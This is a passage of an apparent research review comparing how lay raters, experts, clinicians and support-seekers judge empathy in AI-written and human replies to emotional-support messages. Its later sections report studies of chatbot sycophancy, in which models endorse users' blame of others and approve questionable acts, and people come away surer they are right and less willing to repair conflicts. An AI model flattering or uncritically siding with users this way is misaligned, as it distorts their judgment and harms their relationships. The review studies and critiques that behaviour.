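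| Feature | ChatGPT | Doctors | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personalised, shows active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Validation or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Praise for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |

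ChatGPT validated and praised more than the Reddit doctors did, and gave fewer orders. Praise was rare on both sides, though, and the largest difference was that the doctors' replies seemed more rushed. Because the replies differed in so many ways at once, comparing them provides poor evidence about the effect of warm phrases in particular.

In *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*, Saha, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave three models 24,114 posts from mental health forums on Reddit and compared the models' replies with 138,758 replies by forum members. Their main analysis used GPT-4 Turbo, whose replies were longer, more polite, much more formal and far more similar to one another than the members' replies were. GPT-4 Turbo's replies also contained 70% fewer words such as "I" and "my", and software that detects empathic language scored them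 19% higher.

A reply can use empathic language without suiting the person. A clinical psychologist on the research team rated 100 of the AI replies and gave them an average of 1.82 out of 5 for emotional attunement, citing stock phrases and missed details. The psychologist was the only rater and did not score the forum members' replies for comparison. Still, the low average suggests that the software gave higher scores for phrases that a clinician could find hollow.

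GPT-4 Turbo's replies were closer in meaning to the original posts than the members' replies were. This similarity doesn't necessarily show good listening, because a reply can paraphrase a post without making use of it, or paraphrase it wrongly. When one person asked for help to stop digging ingrown hairs out of their legs, the AI congratulated them on controlling their "face skin picking", which they had never mentioned.

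### The missing question

Few of the AI replies that Gueorguieva and colleagues collected for their first study contained a question. The share was 5.9% for GPT-4 Turbo, 10.9% for Llama 3.1 and 0.9% for Qwen2.5. None of the AI replies shared a personal experience, while 17% of the freelancers' replies did. A chatbot would have to invent such an experience, so it is better that the models left it out, but they could have asked questions without inventing anything.

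The prompt may have discouraged questions by requesting a single reply of limited length. Instructions also seem to affect which other tactics the models use. The models almost never offered practical help when writing as peer supporters. But when Muthukumar asked how a member of a healthcare team would speak to a patient frustrated by a long wait, Claude offered a blanket, water and snacks, and this reply was the highest rated in the study.

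Observers lose little when a reply contains no question, because they have nothing to add to the message and will never see a second reply. They may even see a question as a failure to help.

The support-seeker, unlike an observer, knows things that the message left out. Suppose the person who failed the exam had added, "I can't do this any more." They might mean the accounting course or be thinking of suicide. An observer can assume the first meaning and admire a warm reply about resting and trying again, but a clinician would need to ask which one they meant.

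Saha and colleagues read a sample of 50 posts and their replies, and found members of the mental health forums asking for details so that they could give better-informed answers. The original posters often wrote back to thank them. A rating of the first message alone does not reflect the better advice that a question may lead to.

### Does the wording cause the higher ratings?

Gueorguieva and colleagues call the template "well-liked", but they did not set out to test which template works best. Their evidence is that AI replies tend to follow the template and that raters tend to prefer AI replies. Raters could have been responding to something else, such as fluent prose or the absence of careless remarks. It would help to compare ratings of the freelancers' replies that fitted the template with ratings of those that did not, since this would remove the difference between humans and AI.

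Ruben and colleagues tested which features predicted empathy ratings among replies from the same source. They grouped features that tended to occur together. Among ChatGPT's replies, a group that included validation, reassurance and praise predicted higher ratings, and so did a group made up of seeming unhurried and using collaborative language. Structured, directive guidance did not. Together, all the groups explained 22% of the variation in ratings.

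Among the doctors' replies, the groups explained 62% of the variance. Seeming unhurried fell into the same group as validation and praise, so doctors who seemed unhurried also tended to be warmer. Their replies therefore can't show whether readers valued the unhurried manner or the warmth. ChatGPT's replies offer somewhat better evidence that both matter, although the features were not varied deliberately there either.

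Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked raters whether each reply conveyed understanding, validation and care. These scores partly explained why the same raters found the AI replies more compassionate. But someone who likes a reply for any reason may rate it higher on every scale, so the scores may reflect the overall preference as much as its causes.

Only an experiment can show which features of a reply raise its rating. Researchers could take one reply, replace its validating sentence with a neutral one of the same length, and randomly assign readers to one version or the other. They could do the same with a question, or with a sentence that agrees with the user's account of a quarrel, which readers may easily mistake for validation. The experiments by Ruben and colleagues and by Ovsyannikova and colleagues varied who wrote a reply or who readers believed had written it, but did not vary individual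 features.

Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which peer supporters who received suggested edits from an AI wrote messages that readers found more empathic than those of supporters without the tool. Changing the text can therefore raise ratings even when a person remains the author, but the edits could change many features at once.

The effect of any feature may also fade with repetition. Ruben and colleagues suggest that people may have liked ChatGPT's phrases partly because they rarely hear them from doctors. Their participants each read one reply, and Gueorguieva and colleagues' participants read four to eight by various authors. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening will see the same sequence of paraphrase, validation and advice far more often, and may start to find it clichéd.

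## Do observers, experts and support-seekers agree on what is empathic?

Observers, experts and support-seekers agree only loosely on what is empathic. Experts agree with one another moderately well, crowdworkers agree with experts much less, and neither group predicts very accurately how understood the support-seeker felt. Agreement is highest on things a reader can point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice.

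### Two scores for one reply

Researchers can score a reply for empathy in two ways without following the support-seeker over time. They can ask an observer to rate the words, which measures expressed empathy, or ask the support-seeker how understood the reply made them feel, which measures perceived empathy. Almost any observer would rate "That must be so hard" as empathic, but a widow who has read it on many condolence cards may not feel understood.

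Observers are easier to recruit. *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals* (2023) counted 30 datasets in which outside annotators gave the scores and 13 in which the participants did. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, acknowledge that the two kinds of score may differ, but point out that asking people in distress to rate their replies is difficult and carries ethical risks. (Clients' own perception of empathy, rather than observers' ratings, is what predicts how therapy turns out, according to research cited in *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews*.)

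Sharma and colleagues worked with clinical psychologists to build EPITOME, a widely used scale for observers. It scores three "mechanisms" from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). Their examples all answer someone who has written that they are about to have an anxiety attack:

| Mechanism | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions: the writer's warmth or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
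| Interpretations: understanding of the person's feelings or experience | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations: interest in what the message left out | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

The three scores add up to a total between 0 and 6. A reply that only gives advice or information scores 0, however useful it is.

Sharma and colleagues trained a model to apply EPITOME and ran it on 235,000 exchanges from TalkLife, a peer-support network. Replies averaged 1.09 out of 6 for empathy. Support-seekers generally "liked" strongly empathic replies more often, except when the empathy took the form of questions, which EPITOME calls explorations. Replies with strong explorations received 44% fewer likes than replies with none, but 47% more answers, perhaps because people answer a question instead of liking it. A developer who judged replies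 by likes would conclude that supporters shouldn't ask questions.

The other important scale, from Yin, Jia and Wakslak's *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), measures how heard a reply makes someone feel. In the study, 501 people recorded themselves describing a complex personal situation. Each person received a written reply from another participant or from the chatbot Bing Chat, then rated it on this scale. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did.

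Another 1,449 people then rated these exchanges as observers. They answered six questions about how far the reply would make the other person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen, and three about emotional support, practical advice and the effort behind the reply. These nine items are now called Perceived Empathy, which is slightly misleading when observers answer them, because an observer can only predict what the recipient perceived.

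### Experts, crowdworkers and LLMs on the same conversations

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared three groups of raters on 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets. They used each dataset's own questions, 21 in all. Two of the datasets were EPITOME and Perceived Empathy. The third, Empathetic Dialogues, has one question each on empathy, relevance and fluency. The fourth, Lend an Ear, has three questions about good listening and three about faults: giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself, and dismissing the other person's emotions.

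Humans wrote all the supportive replies in this sample, so the study is only indirect evidence of how people judge a chatbot's replies. The three experts co-wrote the paper. Two are senior professors of communication, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. Their expertise is in supportive communication rather than clinical care, so their ratings should not be treated as clinicians' ratings.

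Across the 21 questions, median agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.58 among the experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the LLM in the main analysis. Northwestern University, where several of the authors work, announced in *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) that AI models judge empathy almost as well as experts and much better than other people.

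That summary is fair only if closeness to these experts counts as accuracy. The LLM also had two advantages. Its prompt contained a long guide to good listening and, for each dataset, three examples scored by the experts, which showed how they apply the scale. And the researchers compared it with the median of the three experts' scores, which is steadier than any one expert's. It is useful to know that an LLM can learn a particular standard from a prompt, but this doesn't show that the standard is right.

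Crowdworkers agreed less with the experts. Kumar and colleagues report a median agreement of 0.33 in their results but 0.20 in their discussion. The 21 values in their table have a median of 0.33, so the lower figure is probably a mistake. Both figures are well below 0.58.

Training may close some of this gap. The crowdworkers who produced the EPITOME scores had up to an hour of phone coaching. Across EPITOME's three questions, their agreement with the experts averages 0.53, the same as the average of the experts' median agreement with one another. Kumar and colleagues conclude that training does not solve the problem, citing the question about explorations, where the crowdworkers reached 0.51 and the experts 0.76. But on the other two questions, the crowdworkers agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with one another. Three questions are too few to settle this, and the comparison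 with a median of three experts favors the crowdworkers, as it favored the LLM.

Crowdworkers were also more generous than experts, giving higher average scores on 18 of the 21 questions. Only three questions ask about faults, so at least 15 of those higher scores were favourable to the writer. On EPITOME, crowdworkers found strong interpretations in 50% of conversations, while experts found them in 20%.

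One supporter in the Lend an Ear conversations wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts marked this as dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as something that happens to everyone. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed, one thought it validated emotions, one thought it encouraged the other person to say more, and one thought it demonstrated understanding. Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay raters give credit for good intentions. The raters may also have put in less effort. A careful reader might take the sentence as solidarity, but it is hard to see how one could take it as an invitation to say more.

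### Who comes closer to the support-seeker?

In the Perceived Empathy conversations, the people who received the replies answered six of the nine questions themselves. Crowdworkers' scores matched these answers better than the experts' scores did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11.

This makes it hard to treat expert scores as the standard, because all six questions ask how the reply would make the other person feel, and the best available evidence about that is the person's own report. The experts agreed with one another on these questions, with median kappas between 0.55 and 0.65, so they were consistently measuring something, but it was not closely related to what recipients reported.

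Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers may simply both have been generous, which would make their scores similar even if neither group judged the replies well. Recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps because it feels rude to mark down someone who tried to help. Crowdworkers may have been generous for the same reason.

An invented example shows how much of the result this could explain. Three support-seekers each rate the reply they received, and two observers rate the same replies:

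| Rater | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Weighted kappa with the support-seekers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support-seekers | 5 | 6 | 7 | |
| Strict observer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.13 |
| Generous observer | 6 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

The strict observer ranks the replies in exactly the right order but scores them three points lower, and kappa falls almost to the experts' 0.11. Strictness alone could therefore produce a kappa that low, even if the experts understood which replies had helped.

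The generous observer's scores are always within one point of the support-seekers' scores, but kappa is 0 because the two sets of scores don't rise and fall together. Shared generosity can widen the gap between crowdworkers and experts, but it cannot by itself explain the crowdworkers' kappa of 0.33, because kappa discounts chance agreement. The crowdworkers must, to some extent, have given higher scores to the replies that support-seekers liked more.

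Inflation is therefore at most half of the explanation. The rest is uncertain, since both figures come from 50 conversations with one recipient each. Yin and colleagues also varied whether recipients believed a human or an AI had written to them, which would make the scores harder for both experts and crowdworkers to predict.

A correlation is a better test here because it isn't affected by how strict a rater is. In *Empathic Conversations* (2022), pairs of crowdworkers discussed upsetting news stories and then rated each other's empathy. Other crowdworkers scored every message as outside observers, and their scores correlated at only 0.13 with the partners' ratings. The observers also agreed poorly with one another (alpha = 0.274). Lay observers, like experts, can therefore miss what a participant perceived. However, nobody in these conversations was looking for support, and partners' ratings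 clustered near the top of the scale.

Recipients' ratings often cluster near the top of the scale. In *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, patients gave their doctor a perfect 100 in 21 of 56 consultations, and the median was 91. Trained raters who watched the videos gave a median of 4.3 out of 10, with scores spread evenly above and below it. In *Observing the Working Alliance in Videoconferencing Psychotherapy for Alcohol Addiction*, clients' ratings of how well they worked with their therapist had almost no correlation with an observer's (0.07). But the clients' scores hardly varied, so there were few differences for the observer's ratings to match.

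High scores from recipients may reflect more than politeness. A patient may be satisfied because the doctor has been kind for ten years, which a rater can't see in one video. They may also be relieved that the lump was harmless. The patient's score combines that history with everything else that went well.

LLM judges have the same difficulty. In *SENSE-7*, an LLM's estimates of empathy had an average correlation of 0.369 with users' own ratings. Users' explanations often mentioned expectations they had never typed into the conversation, so no reader of the transcript could have known about them. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) applied Kumar and colleagues' prompt to 237 conversations with an exercise-coaching chatbot. The highest correlation it reports between an EPITOME score and users' own answers was 0.249, between emotional reactions and how useful users found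 the suggestions. A strong correlation was unlikely, because finding suggestions useful is different from feeling understood.

To find out whether a particular person felt understood, it is better to ask them than any observer. If they are unavailable, a panel of ordinary readers may judge this better than experts. But someone can feel understood by a reply that gets their situation wrong, and an expert who rates that reply lower would be right to disagree with them.

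### What a single empathy score hides

The experts' agreement varied greatly between questions. These nine, from the table by Kumar and colleagues, run from the highest expert agreement to the lowest:

| What raters judged | Experts with one another (median) | Crowdworkers with experts | LLM with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Explores the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
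| Turns the focus to the writer | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Asks questions and encourages elaboration | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Shows empathy (one overall question) | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Dismisses emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Demonstrates understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Communicates understanding (EPITOME's interpretations) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

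Experts can largely agree on whether a reply contains questions or advice, because both are visible in the text. Understanding is harder to judge because a rater has to decide whether a sentence like "being alone is difficult" shows insight into the support-seeker's own loneliness or would fit anyone who mentioned being alone. Competent raters will disagree about this.

The LLM was weakest on dismissiveness, where GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than Gemini. Dismissive replies may have been rare in the sample, and rare labels tend to lower kappa. Even so, anyone who uses an LLM to screen supportive replies would want it to catch dismissiveness above most other faults, and they could not tell from the median of 0.60 across all 21 questions that it might miss it.

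A single score also hides disagreement about what counts as empathy. Advice does not raise the score on EPITOME. Lend an Ear treats unsolicited advice as a fault, while Perceived Empathy counts practical advice as a form of support. *Rapid Assessment of Therapeutic Empathy (RATE)* includes taking action to help the patient among the six components of therapeutic empathy. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that chatbots' replies are full of advice, so the choice of scale could change how large the chatbots' lead over humans appears.

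Adding up component scores can still give different kinds of reply the same total. On EPITOME, "I feel really sad for you" and "Are you feeling alone right now?" both score 2 out of 6, although the first offers sympathy and the second asks for information.

There is still a case for one overall rating. In *Rate My Therapist*, trained raters gave whole counselling sessions a single empathy score from 1 to 7 and reached an intraclass correlation of 0.60. Answers to separate questions can also overlap. Kumar and colleagues found that, for eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, the experts' answers to each could almost be predicted from their answers to the rest. Someone who thinks a reply would make a person feel "seen" will nearly always think it would make them feel "accepted" too.

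One question about feeling understood, ideally answered by the support-seeker, could therefore replace several of those nine with little loss. Asking a question, giving advice and dismissing a feeling each need a separate score, because a reader who likes the reply as a whole may not notice them.

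## Can lay raters see when a reply merely agrees with the user?

Lay raters notice blatant agreement and distrust flattery, but they often don't notice when a reply calmly accepts the user's account of who is to blame. People who receive such replies tend to rate them higher than replies that disapprove of what they did.

### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Chi and colleagues worked with a clinical psychologist to list nine things that a supportive reply can do. They scored almost 9,000 replies for all nine and then used factor analysis, a method that groups measures that rise and fall together. This produced three groups:

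| Group | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating feelings; calming the person; affirming their worth |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation; explaining the psychology of a reaction; disagreeing with the user about blame |
| Endorse | Agreeing about motives or causes; agreeing about blame; intensifying the emotion |

Endorse scores were almost uncorrelated with Soothe scores (0.04) and Reframe scores (−0.10). Knowing how comforting a reply is therefore barely helps predict whether it takes the user's side.

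A scorer first marks each behaviour as present or absent, then rates the strength of those present from 1 to 4. Keeping these steps separate shows whether a rater missed a behaviour or only judged it weaker. For agreement about motives, "It really does look like they weren't prioritizing your needs there" is a 2, and "They clearly don't respect you" is a 3. Level 1 is confusing because its description begins "No endorsement", yet scorers use it only after marking endorsement as present. This wording may cause some of the disagreement between raters.

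The same sentence can fall into different groups depending on the user's message. "You didn't do anything wrong here" is endorsement if the user has just said so, and reframing if the user was blaming themselves. The scheme's instructions are to describe what a reply does, "not whether it was the right thing to say", so a high Endorse score does not by itself mean that the agreement was undeserved.

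The replies came from GPT-5.6 Luna, which answered 2,991 Reddit posts, about half of them venting and half asking for advice. It answered each post three times: once with no special instruction, once as a close friend of the writer and once as the writer's licensed therapist. Two LLM judges scored the replies, and the researchers averaged their scores. The table gives the change from the uninstructed replies in standard deviations:

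| Instruction | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both personas soothed more, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist endorsed less and reframed more. The shifts in endorsement are small by the usual convention, but reply length does not explain them. Adjusting for length widened the gap in endorsement between friend and therapist to 0.43 standard deviations and eliminated the gap in soothing.

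The friend's replies were 13 percentage points more likely than the therapist's to state motives or outcomes as fact and 7 points more likely to agree about blame. They were not reliably more likely to intensify the emotion, so a reader could not spot the extra endorsement by looking for heated language.

Replies to venting also contained more endorsement than replies to requests for advice, by 0.31 standard deviations. In the larger set of posts the researchers sampled from, people used far more all-or-nothing language when venting than when asking for advice. The model may therefore agree most with people who describe their situation in the most absolute terms.

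### What the lay raters missed

Ninety-four American adults each read one post and its three replies in random order, without being told that an AI had written the replies. They scored the replies on a simplified version of the nine behaviours. About three people rated each reply, and Chi and colleagues compared the majority's rating of each behaviour with the ratings on which two clinically trained annotators agreed.

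| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement between individual lay raters (intraclass correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 59% | 0.29 |
| Reframe | 67% | 80% | 0.27 |
| Endorse | 60% | 86% | 0.08 |

The lay majority detected 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. One lay rater's endorsement score for a reply barely predicted another's.

Lay raters found the friend and therapist personas about equally helpful, scoring them 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a gap of less than half a point as equivalent. The raters could partly tell the personas apart, naming the right one 48% of the time against 33% expected by chance, mostly because they recognised the therapist.

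These raters had definitions in front of them and answered direct questions about endorsement. In ordinary preference ratings, people only choose the better of two replies, so they have less reason to look for endorsement and may miss more than 40% of cases.

### How much weight the result can bear

The experts also found endorsement hard to judge. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for soothing but 0.40 for endorsement (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). The instances that both experts marked were presumably the clearer ones, which makes the lay raters' misses more surprising. But there were only two experts, both recruited from a university counselling programme, and a different pair might have picked a different 30 instances.

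A single reply could also contribute up to three of the 30 instances, so the sample may include fewer than 30 replies. The interval around the 60% runs from 42% to 75%, which includes lay raters' 67% for reframing, so the study doesn't establish that people miss endorsement more often than reframing. The very low agreement between individual raters is better evidence that endorsement is unusually hard to judge.

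Groups of lay raters did better than individuals. On endorsement, the lay average agreed with the expert average at 0.41, about as well as the two experts agreed with each other. Averaging makes the lay raters look better in this comparison, but the result suggests that they picked up some of what the experts saw. By the standard formula for averaging raters, an individual reliability of 0.08 rises to about 0.21 with three raters and 0.47 with ten. Averaging more raters would cancel out random differences but would not correct a mistake that most people share.

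The equal helpfulness ratings do not establish that raters are indifferent to endorsement, because the personas differed only slightly in endorsement and also differed in other ways. Comparing replies by the same persona with and without endorsement would be more informative. The equal ratings are not evidence that raters prefer endorsement either. On this evidence, preference data from such raters would do little to discourage endorsement but would not clearly encourage it.

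Chi and colleagues measured the content of replies but did not measure their effects on recipients. Their raters were observers who could not know whether a partner had really been cruel. In some of the 12 missed instances, the reply may have rightly told a mistreated person that the treatment was unfair, which a lay rater could take as a plain description of events.

### Obvious agreement is easier to spot

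Lay raters are much better at detecting agreement when a chatbot has instructions to agree. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had people read a conversation in which a chatbot either agreed with and flattered the user or challenged them. A sample of 291 readers rated the agreeable chatbot 4.46 out of 5 for "uncritical agreement" and the challenging one 2.70, a very large standardized difference of 2.17. The difference was smaller but still large among 295 new readers.

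Readers who saw more uncritical agreement in the chatbot's replies also tended to see more empathy (a correlation of 0.34 in both samples), and they trusted the chatbot no less. They trusted it less when it seemed obsequious, meaning flattering or eager to please.

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested degrees of agreement between these extremes. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro respond to invented conflicts with replies at five levels of agreement, from criticizing the user to glorifying them. The 1,003 participants rated the replies as more sycophantic at each higher level, with an especially sharp rise between mild support and siding firmly with the user. They trusted the AI most, and saw it as most competent, when its replies were neutral or mildly supportive. Both ratings fell once the AI took sides.

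This is good evidence that people don't simply reward as much agreement as they can get. The one exception was in conflicts over personal relationships, the setting closest to emotional support, where the most effusive replies seemed warmer than the merely sycophantic ones.

Both studies used replies written to a set level of agreeableness, and the most agreeable ones also praised the user. GPT-5.6 was not instructed to agree, and when its replies endorsed the user's view, they often did so in a single claim about someone's motives and were otherwise measured. Readers probably treat flattery as a warning sign, and such replies contain little of it.

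### Agreeable advice in personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied people who were, or imagined being, a party to a conflict. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, approved of what a user had done or planned to do:

| Messages | Human replies that approved | AI replies that approved (average) |
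|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | About 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts | Not compared | 47% |

Cheng and colleagues summarise this as models affirming users "49% more often than humans". This appears to mean 49 percentage points, since it is close to the average of the 48-point gap for advice and the 51-point gap for the Reddit posts. The 87% in the table depends on that interpretation.

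The percentages cover only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. The median model gave such a verdict on just 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. The human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% because of how the researchers chose the posts. Any model that sometimes disagreed with Reddit, for whatever reason, would therefore look more approving than humans, but approving in half of these cases is still a lot.

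In an example from The Decoder, someone asked whether it was acceptable to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Sycophancy may be less common in everyday use with newer models. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automatic classifier found it in 9% of conversations seeking guidance from Claude, and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they did not. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. These figures aren't comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues, because the classifier rated whole conversations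 and used a broader test, which included whether Claude held its position when challenged.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read one reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving or disapproving chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower the approved group scored on seven-point scales:

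| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like wording | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologising, acting to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received approval.

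Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the approving AI more and were more inclined to use it again. They gave higher ratings when told that a human had written the reply, but approval swayed their judgment just as much whether they were told it came from a human or an AI. Many described the approving chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". It had only echoed their own view, so they seem to have mistaken agreement for an independent opinion.

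It is less clear how often approval led people into error. In the imagined conflicts, there was at least a human consensus that the participants were in the wrong. In the live chats, nobody had judged who was at fault, and according to the paper's 2025 preprint, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some participants who ended up feeling more in the right may have been correct.

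### Compared with a neutral reply

The experiments also had no neutral condition, so the gaps in the table could arise because approval made people surer of themselves, because criticism made them doubt themselves, or both. The ratings likewise show that people prefer approval to disapproval, but not whether they prefer approval to a balanced reply. Yu and Rau's participants also tended to mark down critical replies.

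Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because participants often took them as approval. *ELEPHANT* (2025) defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", or self-image, which includes avoiding a challenge as well as actively agreeing. By that definition, a reply that doesn't mention an obvious fault can be sycophantic without containing any sentence for a rater to flag.

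In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people who discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic chatbot rated it higher than a neutral one for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for recognising their strengths (d = 0.73), but not reliably higher for information (d = 0.07). In another experiment, 500 people briefly tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

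The neutral chatbot was probably colder than a good balanced reply, though. The researchers used a second AI step to remove both agreement and validating language from its answers, so the preference may partly be for validation rather than agreement. A chatbot that validated people's feelings without endorsing their account would be a better comparison.

The same team found, among 1,099 people, that a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with the neutral one did. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, which measured belief in being right and willingness to repair, but it suggests that part of their effect came from the contrast with disapproval.

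In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, and showed some of them a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered participants' trust in the chatbot and how objective it seemed to them, but had no reliable effect on their belief that they were right or their willingness to repair the conflict.

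The warnings could still have a small benefit. The researchers set a standardized difference of 0.15 as the smallest effect worth detecting, and the confidence intervals for people's belief that they were right extend past that, to about 0.2. People who were warned also felt just as understood by the chatbot, and the researchers suggest that this feeling, rather than a considered view of the chatbot's reliability, may be why its agreement influences people.

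## Do clinicians judge the same replies differently?

When clinicians score single replies to ordinary messages, they usually rate AI-written replies at least as highly as human ones, as lay raters do. But clinicians find more fault than lay raters when explaining their scores, and limited evidence suggests the two groups differ more when judging whole conversations. The next section covers emergencies such as suicidal thoughts, which raise different problems.

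### Clinicians' blind ratings

The health professionals in the Ayers study preferred ChatGPT's replies to doctors' replies, but those doctors had written short forum posts. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, compared AI with experts who wrote at length. They took questions and answers from an advice column in the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, where the experts' answers had a median length of 834 words. They gave a GPT-4 chatbot 20 of the columns as reference material, told it to write like a psychologist with a column, and had it answer the readers' questions from six others. Forty-three licensed clinicians, nearly all psychologists, rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

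The clinicians gave the AI's answers an average of 3.46 out of 5 for scientific quality and the experts' answers 3.21, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI's lead was more reliable on two of three kinds of empathy. Its largest lead was 0.40 points, for seeming to share the reader's feelings. That is equivalent to a standardized difference of about 0.33, well below the 0.87 that Howcroft and colleagues found across medical studies.

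The clinicians correctly identified who wrote an answer only 45% of the time, but 94% of the time they preferred the answer they thought the expert had written. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards experts. But as in the couples study, the raters may have guessed that the expert wrote whichever answer they liked more.

The study is small. The researchers had planned for at least 64 raters but ran out of time and money, and each clinician rated only 2.4 pairs of answers on average. One columnist wrote about two-thirds of the experts' answers, so the study largely compares GPT-4 with that columnist.

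*Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) tested replies closer to clinical work, in internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Patients in this treatment work through online exercises to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, and exchange messages with a therapist. The researchers wrote five fictional messages from patients with functional somatic disorder, which means persistent physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. Four psychologists who had worked in the programme wrote the human replies, taking a median of 18 minutes each. Llama 3.1 wrote the others from the same summary of the treatment, at nearly the same length, and the researchers always used its first attempt.

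Fifty-four clinicians rated the replies blind. The table shows some of their average scores alongside those from the Swedish study, all out of 5:

| Study and measure | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Franke Föyen and colleagues, scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 |
| Franke Föyen and colleagues, emotional empathy | 3.45 | 3.05 |
| Lamm and colleagues, overall quality | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| Lamm and colleagues, helpfulness | 3.85 | 3.93 |
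| Lamm and colleagues, empathy | 4.31 | 4.08 |

In both studies the AI's lead was clearer for empathy than for quality or helpfulness. Clinicians may therefore notice the same warmth as lay raters but give it less weight when they judge whether a reply is useful.

The written comments in the CBT study were less favourable to the AI than the scores. Clinicians described Llama's replies as polished but generic, and sometimes so empathetic that they failed to challenge the patient. They found the human replies less tidy, but more personal and concrete.

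Too much sympathy could be a clinical fault. In a hypothetical case, a patient with constant fatigue writes that she skipped this week's short walk because she felt worn out. A warm reply might tell her to rest and be kind to herself. A CBT therapist might sympathise too, then ask whether she could manage five minutes tomorrow, because the treatment aims to reverse a habit of avoiding activity.

It is unclear why the scores did not reflect these complaints. Lamm and colleagues suggest that a single question about quality may be too coarse to capture them, or that raters were more likely to comment when something bothered them. Only 30 of the 54 clinicians wrote comments, though their scores were similar to the rest.

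### The same replies, rated by both groups

Neither of those studies had lay raters. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg, 2026) compared lay and professional raters, using questions from ung.no, a Norwegian government service where professionals answer young people's anonymous questions. The raters were 123 school students aged 16 to 20 and 31 professionals who write answers for the service. Each rater read two questions, both with a pair of unlabelled answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a professional, and said which answer they would recommend.

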